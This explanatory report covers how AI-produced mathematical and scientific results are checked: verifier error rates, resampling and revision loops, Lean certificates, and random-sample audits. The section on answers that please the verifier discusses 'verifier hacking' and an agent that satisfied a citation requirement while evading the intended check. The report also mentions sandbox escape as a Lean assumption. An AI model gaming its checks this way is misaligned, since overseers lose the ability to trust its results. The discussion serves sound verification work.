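The tests used deliberately weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. Newer models would probably catch more of these errors, but they would also have to check subtler proofs by newer systems. The design also limits performance, because the second stage can only test the possible errors that the first stage flags. OSVerify had already reached that limit on Hard2Verify, so training the second stage didn't help.

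### When the human labels are wrong

Measuring a verifier accurately requires accurate labels, and even expert labels can be wrong. Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions by AI models, with all 1,860 steps labelled by experts with PhD-level mathematics. By those labels, 42 solutions were entirely correct. Nie and colleagues re-examined the set and concluded that five of the 42 were wrong, which a human expert independently confirmed.

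One of the five concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution claimed that every cut must run all the way across. One rectangle above two side by side is a counterexample. No three share a corner, but the cut between the lower two stops at the upper one. The rest of the argument depended on the false claim, but the annotators had marked the solution as valid.

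Labeling mistakes like this matter most for strict verifiers. Under the original labels, a verifier that caught all five errors would have been scored as wrongly rejecting 5 of 42 correct solutions, or 12%, which exceeds a 5% limit even though those rejections were right. Human experts also disagree about borderline cases, as First Proof's referees did, so some of a verifier's apparent errors will reflect a different standard.

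### The eleven OpenAI preprints

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. They report that it found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and that OpenAI's internal models had missed them. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

So far, the claim rests on the developers' own account. They say human experts confirmed the mistakes but don't name the experts. Liu repeats the claim, but he co-wrote the OSVerify paper, so his notes are not independent confirmation. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 of its October manuscripts because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These revisions give the claim some indirect support, since they mean the release contained errors of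 this kind, but they don't establish that OSVerify found those errors.

Even if the claim is entirely true, it is little evidence of how well OSVerify would work as a filter. The paper doesn't report how many of the program's other flags in those preprints the experts dismissed, so nobody can calculate its false alarm rate. And if all 11 main conclusions are sound, a filter that rejected all 11 papers would have discarded 11 good theorems. The program would be much more useful here as a source of corrections.

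### Sampling until something passes

If a verifier rejects an answer, a system can keep generating new ones until one is accepted. This produces more accepted answers but doesn't make them more reliable. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability TA and wrong answers with probability FA. Each attempt then produces a right answer that is accepted with probability p·TA, and a wrong answer that is accepted with probability (1 − p)·FA. Rejected attempts don't change these probabilities, so the first accepted answer is right with probability p·TA / (p·TA + (1 − p)·FA), however many attempts it took.

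With p = 0.1, TA = 0.9 and FA = 0.2, the outcomes for one problem are:

| | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with a right answer accepted | 9% | 32% |
| Ends with a wrong answer accepted | 18% | 64% |
| Ends with nothing accepted | 73% | 4% |
| Precision of accepted answers | 33% | 33% |

Ten attempts more than triple both the yield of right answers and the number of wrong answers that pass the check. If a right answer saves 10 hours and a wrong one wastes 30, as in the previous section, the user loses 4.5 hours per problem with one attempt and 16 hours with ten.

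In a batch of mixed difficulty, precision falls when the system retries problems that have no accepted answer yet. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of being right on half of the problems and a 1% chance on the rest. After one attempt at each problem, 61% of the accepted answers are right. If the system keeps trying until every problem has an accepted answer, the figure drops to 43%, because the extra answers come mostly from the hard problems, where nearly every accepted answer is wrong.

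Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) demonstrated this limit with programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They generated at least 50 programs per task with each of several models, used the tasks' ordinary unit tests as the verifier, and then checked whether the accepted programs worked by running a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time. When Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The models are now obsolete, but the arithmetic behind the limit still applies.

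Later work has tried to raise the limit by improving the verifier. The OSVerify results suggest that extra computation helps more when it is used to search for errors than to repeat a verdict. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proposes combining a weak verifier that uses few resources with a strong one that uses more, such as an expert. The best policy sets two thresholds on the weak verifier's score. The system accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and uses the strong verifier only for those in between. In experiments on mathematical reasoning and on tasks requiring a series of decisions, this was about as reliable as using the strong verifier every time and took far fewer resources. It works well only if the weak verifier's scores are well calibrated and clearly separate good answers from bad ones.

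Systems that build long arguments need an even better verifier. Danus, another system described by Liu, has several AI workers prove small facts, which they can use in later proofs once a verifier has accepted them. In one run, the verifier accepted 3,157 facts, and the main theorem depended on 499 of them. If each accepted fact had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 499 were right would be below 1%. At 99.9%, it would be about 61%. A mathematician had already proved the main results independently, which is better evidence for them than the verifier's approval. Liu lists occasional false acceptances among Danus's limitations and gives them as a reason for building OSVerify.

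### When revision helps and when it hurts

Instead of starting again after a rejection, a system can revise the answer. Aletheia works in this way. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) sets out a typical version of the loop:

1. A prover writes a proof.
2. A verifier accepts it, or rejects it and reports where the problem is and what evidence there is for it.
3. The prover receives its old proof along with the report and writes a new version.
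4. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a proof or after a fixed number of rounds. A person then checks an accepted proof.

The report makes revision more promising than a fresh attempt. Nie and colleagues cite earlier research in which models often failed to find an error but could correct it once given its location. *ReasFlow* (2026) describes a similar loop for applied mathematics and reports that the system caught circular arguments, hidden assumptions and mishandled boundary cases. Those examples come from the system's own case studies, so they don't show how much it missed.

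Revision can also spoil an answer that was right. Let r be the chance that revising a rejected wrong answer repairs it, and s the chance that revising a rejected right answer ruins it. One round of revision then changes the share of right answers by

(1 − p)(1 − FA)r − p(1 − TA)s

With TA = 0.9, FA = 0.2, and r and s both 0.3, a batch that starts at 50% right gains 10.5 percentage points. A batch that starts at 95% right loses about 1.7 points, because it has few errors to repair and many good answers to damage. The break-even point is 89%. If the model has no verifier and revises everything, the break-even point falls to 50%. This helps explain another finding cited by Nie and colleagues, that self-correction without outside feedback can fail to improve reasoning. Revision can also damage reports, as when research agents lost supported claims and citations while revising their drafts.

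Repeated checking also gives a flawed proof more chances to be accepted. Suppose that a proof has a flaw the prover can't repair, and the verifier has a 20% chance of missing it each time. After ten rounds, the chance that the verifier has accepted the proof at least once is 89%. The true figure is probably lower, because a verifier that spots a flaw once will often spot it again. Still, a proof that passes on the tenth round deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first. The loop can also fail without accepting a wrong proof. When Rethlas, an earlier system by some of Danus's developers, made three attempts at the problem that Danus later solved, its verifier accepted none of the drafts.

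In a case Liu describes, successfully repairing one error in a proof was poor evidence that the whole proof was sound. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Kamnitzer, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. Liu doesn't say whether the repair introduced the second error or it was there from the start.

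### Errors that the writer and the checker share

In many of these loops, the same model writes and checks the output. The 2025 protocol uses GPT-5 for both roles and changes only the instructions. A model that overlooks a missing case when writing a proof may well overlook it again when reviewing the proof.

A second verifier helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two verifiers each accept 90% of right results (TA = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (FA = 0.2), and a result must pass both. If their errors are independent, together they accept 81% of right results and 4% of wrong ones. When 10% of results are right (p = 0.1), this raises precision from 33% with one verifier to 69% with both. If the two verifiers always make the same mistakes, precision stays at 33%.

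One common precaution is to have a new agent review the work, because it hasn't followed the original agent's reasoning and so can't be misled by it. But if the new agent runs on the same model, it may miss the same errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, had groups of agents do research in optimization and physical science, with a new agent reviewing every result. They report finding no major scientific error in the part they have checked so far, but estimate that checking everything would take them months.

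The cases that Liu reports suggest that the method of checking can matter more than whether the checking model comes from another developer. Liu and two colleagues had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify found one while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. OSVerify also used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it found the reported mistakes in OpenAI's preprints. These cases make it doubtful that a model from another developer is necessary or sufficient for finding errors. They are weak evidence about how often one would help, because OSVerify's developers chose the cases and nobody counted the errors that OSVerify missed and other reviewers would have found.

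Agreement between models can also make a verifier look better than it is. To support their design, Nie and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b was much better at judging single allegations than whole solutions, scoring 0.90 for allegations and 0.68 for solutions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But people labelled the solutions, while GPT-6 Astra labelled the allegations, so part of the difference may come from two OpenAI models agreeing with each other. The rejection rates in the table above don't have this problem, because they are based on whole-solution labels that people made or confirmed.

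Outside tools fail in different ways from language models, which makes them a better complement. A convincing explanation doesn't affect whether a program passes a test. The hidden tests in the study by Stroebl and colleagues exposed errors that the ordinary tests had missed. But *When to Trust the Cheap Check* points out that such tools usually certify only a narrow aspect of the output. Running the code can confirm a calculation without establishing that it was the right one to do. Proof checkers such as Lean go much further, but only for arguments that someone has translated into their language.

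### Answers that learn to please the verifier

A verifier's false-accept rate depends partly on which wrong answers it receives. Suppose that a verifier rejects every wrong answer with an obvious error and accepts every wrong answer with only subtle errors. If 20% of a model's wrong answers have only subtle errors, the false-accept rate is 20%. Training the model by rewarding whatever the verifier accepts discourages obvious errors but not subtle ones. Once 60% of the model's wrong answers have only subtle errors, the false-accept rate is 60%, although the verifier hasn't changed. If half of all answers are right both before and after training, and the verifier accepts 90% of those, the share of accepted answers that are right drops from 82% to 60%.

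In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the exploitation of a verifier during training "verifier hacking". Stroebl and colleagues had warned in 2024 that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers might learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses instead of solving the task.

Something similar can happen without any training. Rethlas requires its agent to quote the full statement of every outside theorem it uses, so that the verifier can check it. One proof needed a theorem whose statement the agent would have had to copy from a copyrighted book. The agent instead cited a related theorem from a survey. This met the requirement, but the survey's version lacked the part the proof needed, so the verifier still could not check the theorem the proof relied on.

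Developers can reduce the risk by keeping one check out of both training and the revision loop, as the hidden tests were in the programming study. They also need to remeasure the verifier's accept rates whenever the model that writes the answers changes, because rates measured on the old model's mistakes may not apply to the new model's.

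## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

A language model judges whether a proof is correct, and its error rates vary with the proofs it is given. A proof checker such as Lean instead tests every step against fixed logical rules, so it almost never accepts an invalid proof. But it can check only what someone has written in its formal language, and people often assume that a passed check covers more than that.

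### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematics. A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. Here is a very small example, adapted from *Lean (proof assistant)*, an encyclopedia article:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions A and B, if h is a proof of "A and B", then "B and A" is true. The second line is the proof term, which pairs the two halves of h, a proof of A (h.left) and a proof of B (h.right), in the opposite order. Lean checks that the result is a proof of B followed by a proof of A, as the statement requires. If the second line were ⟨h.left, h.right⟩, Lean would reject it because the proofs would be in the wrong order.

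Proof terms for serious theorems are enormous, so people and AI models rarely write them out. They write shorter commands, which a large part of Lean called the elaborator expands into a term. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that term step by step, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains. As long as the kernel works, a mistake by the model or the elaborator can't produce a false theorem. Most proofs also use Mathlib, a shared library of over a million lines of formalized mathematics, according to Lean's website.

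Someone who hears that a result is "checked in Lean" may want to know three different things:

- Does the Lean file prove its formal statement?
- Does that statement express the intended claim?
- Is the argument in the accompanying paper correct?

The kernel answers only whether the file proves its formal statement.

### Gaps, axioms and bugs

Even that answer can be wrong or incomplete, and different tools detect different problems.

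| Problem | Effect | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The word `sorry` in a proof | Stands in for a missing step, so everything built on it is unproved | Axiom listing |
| An extra axiom | Assumes something instead of proving it | Axiom listing |
| `native_decide` | Lets compiled code settle a calculation, so a compiler error could matter | Axiom listing |
| A swapped statement | Proves a different theorem from the one announced | Comparator |
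| A bug in the kernel | Lets an invalid proof through | Other proof checkers |
| A wrong definition or a mistranslated claim | Proves something other than what people intended | A person who reads the statement |

The Lean command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem's proof depends on. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on a company blog, explains that Mathlib uses three standard axioms. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

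Comparator is a program for checking proofs from an untrusted source. It takes two files, a challenge containing the intended statement and a solution containing the proof. According to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, a successful run guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. Comparing the statements matters because a Lean file can redefine its notation, so a theorem that looks right may mean something else. The guarantee assumes that the kernel is correct and that the AI's code can't escape the sandbox.

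The kernel can itself contain bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, that relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. An independent checker, nanoda, also accepted it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) uses the case to question the value of independent checkers, and its author knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, views such checkers more favourably in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). He points out that the false proof needed unrelated bugs in Lean and nanoda to pass both, and that nanoda's had been fixed before anyone reported Lean's, so only an outdated version of nanoda accepted the proof.

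Lean has since gained stronger checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which comes with a proof that its checking method is consistent if ordinary set theory is. A compiler bug could still affect con-leche, so a second version, con-ron, uses a different programming language. An error would now have to get past several programs that share little code, so a kernel bug is a small worry for any proof that people have rechecked this way.

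### True statements that miss the point

A faulty statement is harder to detect. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. In Lean, one can write that above every number N there is such a p:

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p > N, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

Now replace "and" (∧) with "implies" (→):

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p > N, Nat.Prime p → Nat.Prime (p + 2)
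```

This means that above every N there is a number p such that, if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime. Any p that isn't prime satisfies the condition, because the "if" part is false. The even number 2N + 4 always works, so the statement has a very short proof. The kernel would rightly accept that proof, and the axiom listing would show nothing unusual, but the theorem has no bearing on twin primes.

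A faulty statement can also be false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by Kevin Buzzard, gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. People would probably notice this mistake because every attempt at a proof would fail, but failed proofs would not reveal a mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove.

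Comparator doesn't help if the challenge file already contains the mistake. Someone has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, and that can be a lot of work. Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom Math has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

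He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes sense up to a point. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a wrong definition removed a group from the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But if a definition were so loose that it added extra groups to the list, the proof might still go through.

Sometimes the Lean code omits the main claim. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 theorems that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem. Still, a reader who saw only "includes Lean code" beside that manuscript could easily think the conjecture was settled.

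### Erdős Problem 75

The informal statement can also be wrong before anyone translates it. Erdős misstated Problem 75, and Aletheia correctly solved the misstated version. If someone had translated that version exactly into Lean, Comparator would have confirmed the match and the kernel would have accepted a correct proof, but the result still wouldn't have answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

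A suspiciously easy proof often reveals a misstatement, as it would in the twin prime example. The misstated Problem 75 was nontrivial, so its proof gave no such clue. Finding the mistake required knowing what Erdős intended, and comparing the database with a Lean file could not reveal that. A faithful formalization therefore requires that the written problem match the intended one and that the formal statement match the written problem.

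### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The claimed result is that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. Liu distinguishes this from the unforced version of the problem and says the accompanying Lean certificate is about 230,000 lines long.

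Bastounis and colleagues compared passages in OpenAI's paper with the Lean theorems that most closely resemble them. Their main example is Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns an equation N(φ) = F, where F is a periodic function of two variables and N is a particular combination of first derivatives. It bounds the solution φ and its derivatives up to order m in terms of F and F's derivatives. The two versions differ in how many derivatives of F they need:

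- paper: size of φ up to order m ≤ C × size of F up to order m + 4
- Lean: size of φ up to order m ≤ K × size of F up to order m + 5

The difference comes from how each proof sums an infinite series. Both break F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies a wave's contribution by up to |k|^m, and solving the equation multiplies it by up to another |k|. A bound on j derivatives of F divides the contribution by |k|^j. With j = m + 4, the terms shrink like 1/|k|³, fast enough for the sum over all pairs to converge. The Lean proof reuses a general result that requires terms of size 1/|k|⁴, so it needs one more derivative of F.

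The Lean bound is weaker because it assumes more about F. The paper's bound may still be right, since the counting above suggests that m + 4 derivatives are enough if the paper is right about how many derivatives solving the equation uses up. But Lean didn't check that bound, so a mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere has to check the paper's argument.

The second example is a pressure estimate that the paper uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds an integral using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean version also uses the size of the gradient of that difference, and is proved by a different method. Neither bound is a weaker form of the other, though the Lean version is stronger in one respect because it holds at every time instead of almost every time.

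Bastounis and colleagues attribute such changes to how a model produces a Lean proof. The model uses the written argument as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts the theorem. This process doesn't reward keeping the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it. Correct arguments can change too. When the team gave ChatGPT a valid proof about symmetric matrices that began by rewriting the matrix in diagonal form, ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that skipped this step and relied on the matrix's symmetry instead. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to check the second translation.

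The study explicitly makes no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, but it treats the Lean code as evidence that the theorem is true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, believes the code represents a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is plausible, and both proofs could be valid. But by offering this explanation, OpenAI also concedes the study's main point, because a Lean check of one proof can't establish that the other is sound.

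Liu describes the dispute as partly about whether the formal statement captures the informal one. The study's two detailed examples are narrower, since they concern intermediate estimates and not the final theorem. They also don't show how common such mismatches are. The team looked closely at two passages and then asked GPT-6 Astra about them, but they told the model in the prompts that they suspected a mistranslation, so its agreement adds little evidence. The team expects to find similar mismatches in OpenAI's related proof about the Euler equations but hasn't examined it in the same detail.

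The study also argues that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. This rules out a program that translates every possible text faithfully, but it doesn't stop people from checking whether a particular paper matches its Lean code.

### The August certificates

OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, on long-standing problems in areas such as sphere packing, group theory and the theory of computation, raise the same issue. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that a model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then "formalized each argument in a Lean certificate".

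noze found that the ten main files contain no `sorry`, no added axioms and no use of `native_decide`. That is good evidence that the formal theorems are proved. To make the statements easier to check, the release lists twelve main results with the exact name of each Lean theorem, so a specialist can start with those instead of 249 pages of text. The files gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", which means that at release nobody should have assumed an expert had read them.

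Until someone compares each certificate with its manuscript, the Navier–Stokes study gives a reason to doubt that they follow the same argument, even though OpenAI describes the certificates as formalizations of the manuscripts' arguments. OpenAI had taken a different approach in May, when its model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Nine mathematicians checked that proof and wrote a paper explaining it, so readers had an argument that people had understood.

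Liu reports that by November, researchers had raised the possibility that some key ideas in the ten results came from their own unpublished work. The results still had their certificates, but a Lean check can't establish who deserves credit for the ideas in a proof.

### The November proofs

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a short note instead of a conventional paper. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he said a printed proof would be far too long for anyone to check.

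The evidence that the formal proof is valid is very strong. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued the next day, certified both the theorem's statement and its proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers in different programming languages had accepted it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems use only the three standard axioms. Claude had also written one of the checkers, con-leche, under close human supervision, but the evidence doesn't depend on that checker alone, because Lean's official kernel and nanoda accepted the proof too.

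The code also almost certainly proves the right statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described Mathlib's formal version of the hypothesis more than a year earlier. Alpöge therefore didn't write the statement his code had to prove, and specialists had already examined it. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matches Mathlib's version. His code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland's checks covered that theorem too, but the comparison in the joint statement covered only the original hypothesis.

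Understanding the proof will take longer than checking it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by December the Oxford mathematician James Maynard had remarked that no human yet fully understood the argument, and the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize. The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are also still working through a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI. They haven't reached a verdict on that draft, but they can read its argument, whereas Alpöge's machine-checked proof includes very little for people to read.

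In a second announcement on the same day, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge released a proof that unforced Navier–Stokes flows can also break down, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu wrote his notes later that month, nobody had independently checked the proof, and its numerical part hadn't been released. Even with the Lean code, this result is therefore much less well established than the Riemann proof.

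The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to how hard it is to trust. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib fits on one line, so people could check it quickly despite the 17 million lines behind it. Also in November, Mehta reported in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents had turned the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The aim of that project is to translate the whole work, about 7,654 pages of definitions and theorems. The kernel can check all the proofs, but someone would have to compare thousands of statements with the originals to know that the translation is faithful.

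Compiling code on this scale can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile it only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A useful verification status should therefore identify who compiled the code as well as which checkers accepted it.

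### Automatic checks in other fields

Outside mathematics, most automatic checks prove less, but the same three questions apply to them.

Re-running an analysis checks the formal claim only in a narrow sense, by testing whether the code and data produce the reported number. It doesn't show that the number supports the scientific claim or that the paper describes the analysis correctly. If Kosmos's mix-up with the mice was in its code, running that code again would produce the same misleading correlation.

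Passing a test suite establishes that a program gives the expected output only for the limited set of inputs tested. It is some evidence that the program does what its users want, but only if the tests reflect what they want, and audits have found popular suites that don't. Tests also don't check the programmer's explanation of why the code works.

Formal proof can cover every input instead of a sample. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how an AI model translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The translation passed a test suite, and the model also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gibibyte returns the original. The proof doesn't show that the program makes data smaller, since a program that left all data unchanged would have the same property.

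*Clever* (2025), a benchmark of 161 programming tasks, tests whether the formal requirement is the intended one. A model must turn an English description into a formal requirement, prove it equivalent to one that people wrote, and then write a program and prove that it meets the requirement. This is a strong check, but it needs a trusted requirement to compare against, which most software lacks. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI agents wrote both the requirements and the proofs for three existing programs. They produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of usefulness than the number of theorems, since an agent that chooses its own requirements can choose easy ones.

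Some results come with a numerical certificate, a set of numbers that make the claim easy to check, even if they were hard to find. Liu describes one from August 2026, when Alpöge and two colleagues announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668 that they had found with Claude's help. This is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A short program can check all 222,778 pairs of rows, which settles whether the grid has the property without relying on any written account of how Claude found it. The definition is also short enough that few people will doubt it is the intended one.

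Certificates are also common in planning and logistics. Suppose a company needs ten parts, and one supplier charges $2 each and another $3. A program proposes buying all ten from the cheaper supplier for $20, and its certificate is the number 2, a lower bound on the price of any part. Ten parts must then cost at least $20, which proves that no plan is cheaper for the problem as the program received it. If the cheaper supplier has only six parts in stock and nobody told the program, the certificate is still valid, but the company can't carry out the plan.

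## How can people check a batch too large to read in full?

Few AI results come with a certificate of this kind, so someone has to read them, and there are often too many. OpenAI's guide to its 722 October manuscripts is about 40 pages long, and Infobae reports that Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even the list of abstracts overwhelming. A few people can still estimate how much of such a batch is wrong by doing an audit, which means carefully checking a random sample.

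### Reading a random sample

An audit has four steps:

1. List every result in the batch and decide what will count as an error.
2. Have a computer pick results at random, so that each has the same chance of selection.
3. Check every result it picks, including the long and tedious ones.
4. Report the share that is wrong, with an interval.

If an auditor checks 60 results drawn at random from a large batch and finds 3 wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 14%. If none of the 60 is wrong, the error rate could still be about 5%, because a sample of 60 from a batch with that error rate would contain no errors 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). As a rule of thumb, when a sample of n results contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. An auditor who wants to show that fewer than 1% of results are wrong therefore needs a sample of about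 300 with no errors.

The width of the interval depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the batch size, so a sample of 60 results is about as informative for a batch of 100,000 as for one of 1,000. The auditor needs roughly four times as many results to halve the width. For example, 12 errors in 240 results give an interval of about 3% to 9%.

People are most likely to take shortcuts on the third step. Suppose the checkers give up on six of the 60 results because they are too hard to follow, and find 3 errors in the other 54. Leaving out the six gives an error rate of 5.6%. If all six were wrong, the rate would be 9 in 60, or 15%. Results that are too hard to check are probably not typical, so the auditor should report both figures.

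Checking related results, such as the statements from one Kosmos report, also provides less information than checking the same number of independent ones. OpenAI grouped its 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results, so an auditor should sample whole families or report a wider interval.

### Errors that people happen to find

OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts and revised 14, or 2.4% in total. That is a lower bound on the share that needed some correction, because it counts only the problems that somebody noticed. It isn't an estimate of the error rate, since some problems went unnoticed if readers missed them, and not all of the known ones were errors in proofs. Nobody knows what share of the manuscripts people read closely or what share of the problems they caught. If they read a fifth and caught half of the problems in them, and if those manuscripts were typical,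 the 17 known cases would imply about 170 in the whole release.

Readers also choose which manuscripts to read. The thirty Kevin Buzzard looked at were in number theory, his own field, so even a perfect check of them would reveal little about the geometry or logic in the release. Other readers choose the famous problems, where errors may be more common because the proofs are harder, or less common because OpenAI took more care.

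Looking where errors are likely is sensible if the aim is to fix them. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test about long documents, looked for wrong reference answers among questions that one AI system had answered confidently but scored zero on. The paper describes this method as efficient but acknowledges that the error rate of the whole test remains unmeasured, and that measuring it would require a uniform random audit. An auditor who samples at random will spend most of the time on correct results, but needs them to estimate the error rate.

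### Sampling each group separately

An auditor can do some of both by dividing the batch into groups, or strata, and drawing a random sample from each. The groups might be fields, so that specialists can read their own, or levels of verification status or importance. In this invented batch of 1,000 results, the auditor draws extra results from the group that readers care about most:

| Group | Results | Sampled | Wrong | Share wrong |
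|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main theorem checked in Lean | 400 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Unchecked, minor problem | 500 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Unchecked, well-known problem | 100 | 50 | 10 | 20% |

Of the 120 sampled results, 15 (12.5%) are wrong. This overstates the batch's error rate, because results on well-known problems make up a much larger share of the sample than of the batch. The right estimate weights each group's error rate by its share of the batch: 0.4 × 0% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 7%. A simple random sample of 120 would have included only about 12 results on well-known problems, too few to estimate their error rate well. The first group needs more checking, since finding no errors in 20 results is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

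The same mistake can make a batch look better than it is. *MIRROR* (2026), a test of how well language models judge their own abilities, reports an audit of 420 of its automatically produced labels that found one genuine labelling error, a rate of 0.24%. But 220 of those labels came from one experiment, which the auditor checked in full without finding any such errors. The one error was among 50 labels drawn at random from another experiment, so the estimated error rate for that experiment is 2%, with an interval from under 1% to about 10%.

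Dividing a batch into groups can also show how much a search misses. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) describes a detector that flags suspicious items in AI benchmarks based on unusual patterns in models' answers. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. At those rates, if the detector flagged 50 of 1,000 items, about 41 of the flagged items and 29 of the other 950 would be faulty. Someone who reviewed only the flagged items would find most of the faults with little effort, but would miss about 40% of them and have no way of knowing it.

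### Combining model grades with human grades

If a language model can grade the whole batch, people can use its grades to make a small human sample go further. A method for this comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It works as follows:

1. The model grades every result, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
2. People grade a random subset without seeing the model's grades.
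3. For each result in the subset, the auditor subtracts the model's grade from the human grade. The average difference measures the model's bias.
4. The auditor adds this average to the model's average grade for the whole batch.

*PERRY* (2025), which applies related ideas to the evaluation of decision-making policies, gives the formula for a mean. With f for the model's grades, Y for the human grades, N results graded by the model and n graded by people, it is

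estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

where the first sum covers the large set and the second covers the subset.

Suppose the model accepts 800 of 1,000 results, and people grade a random 100:

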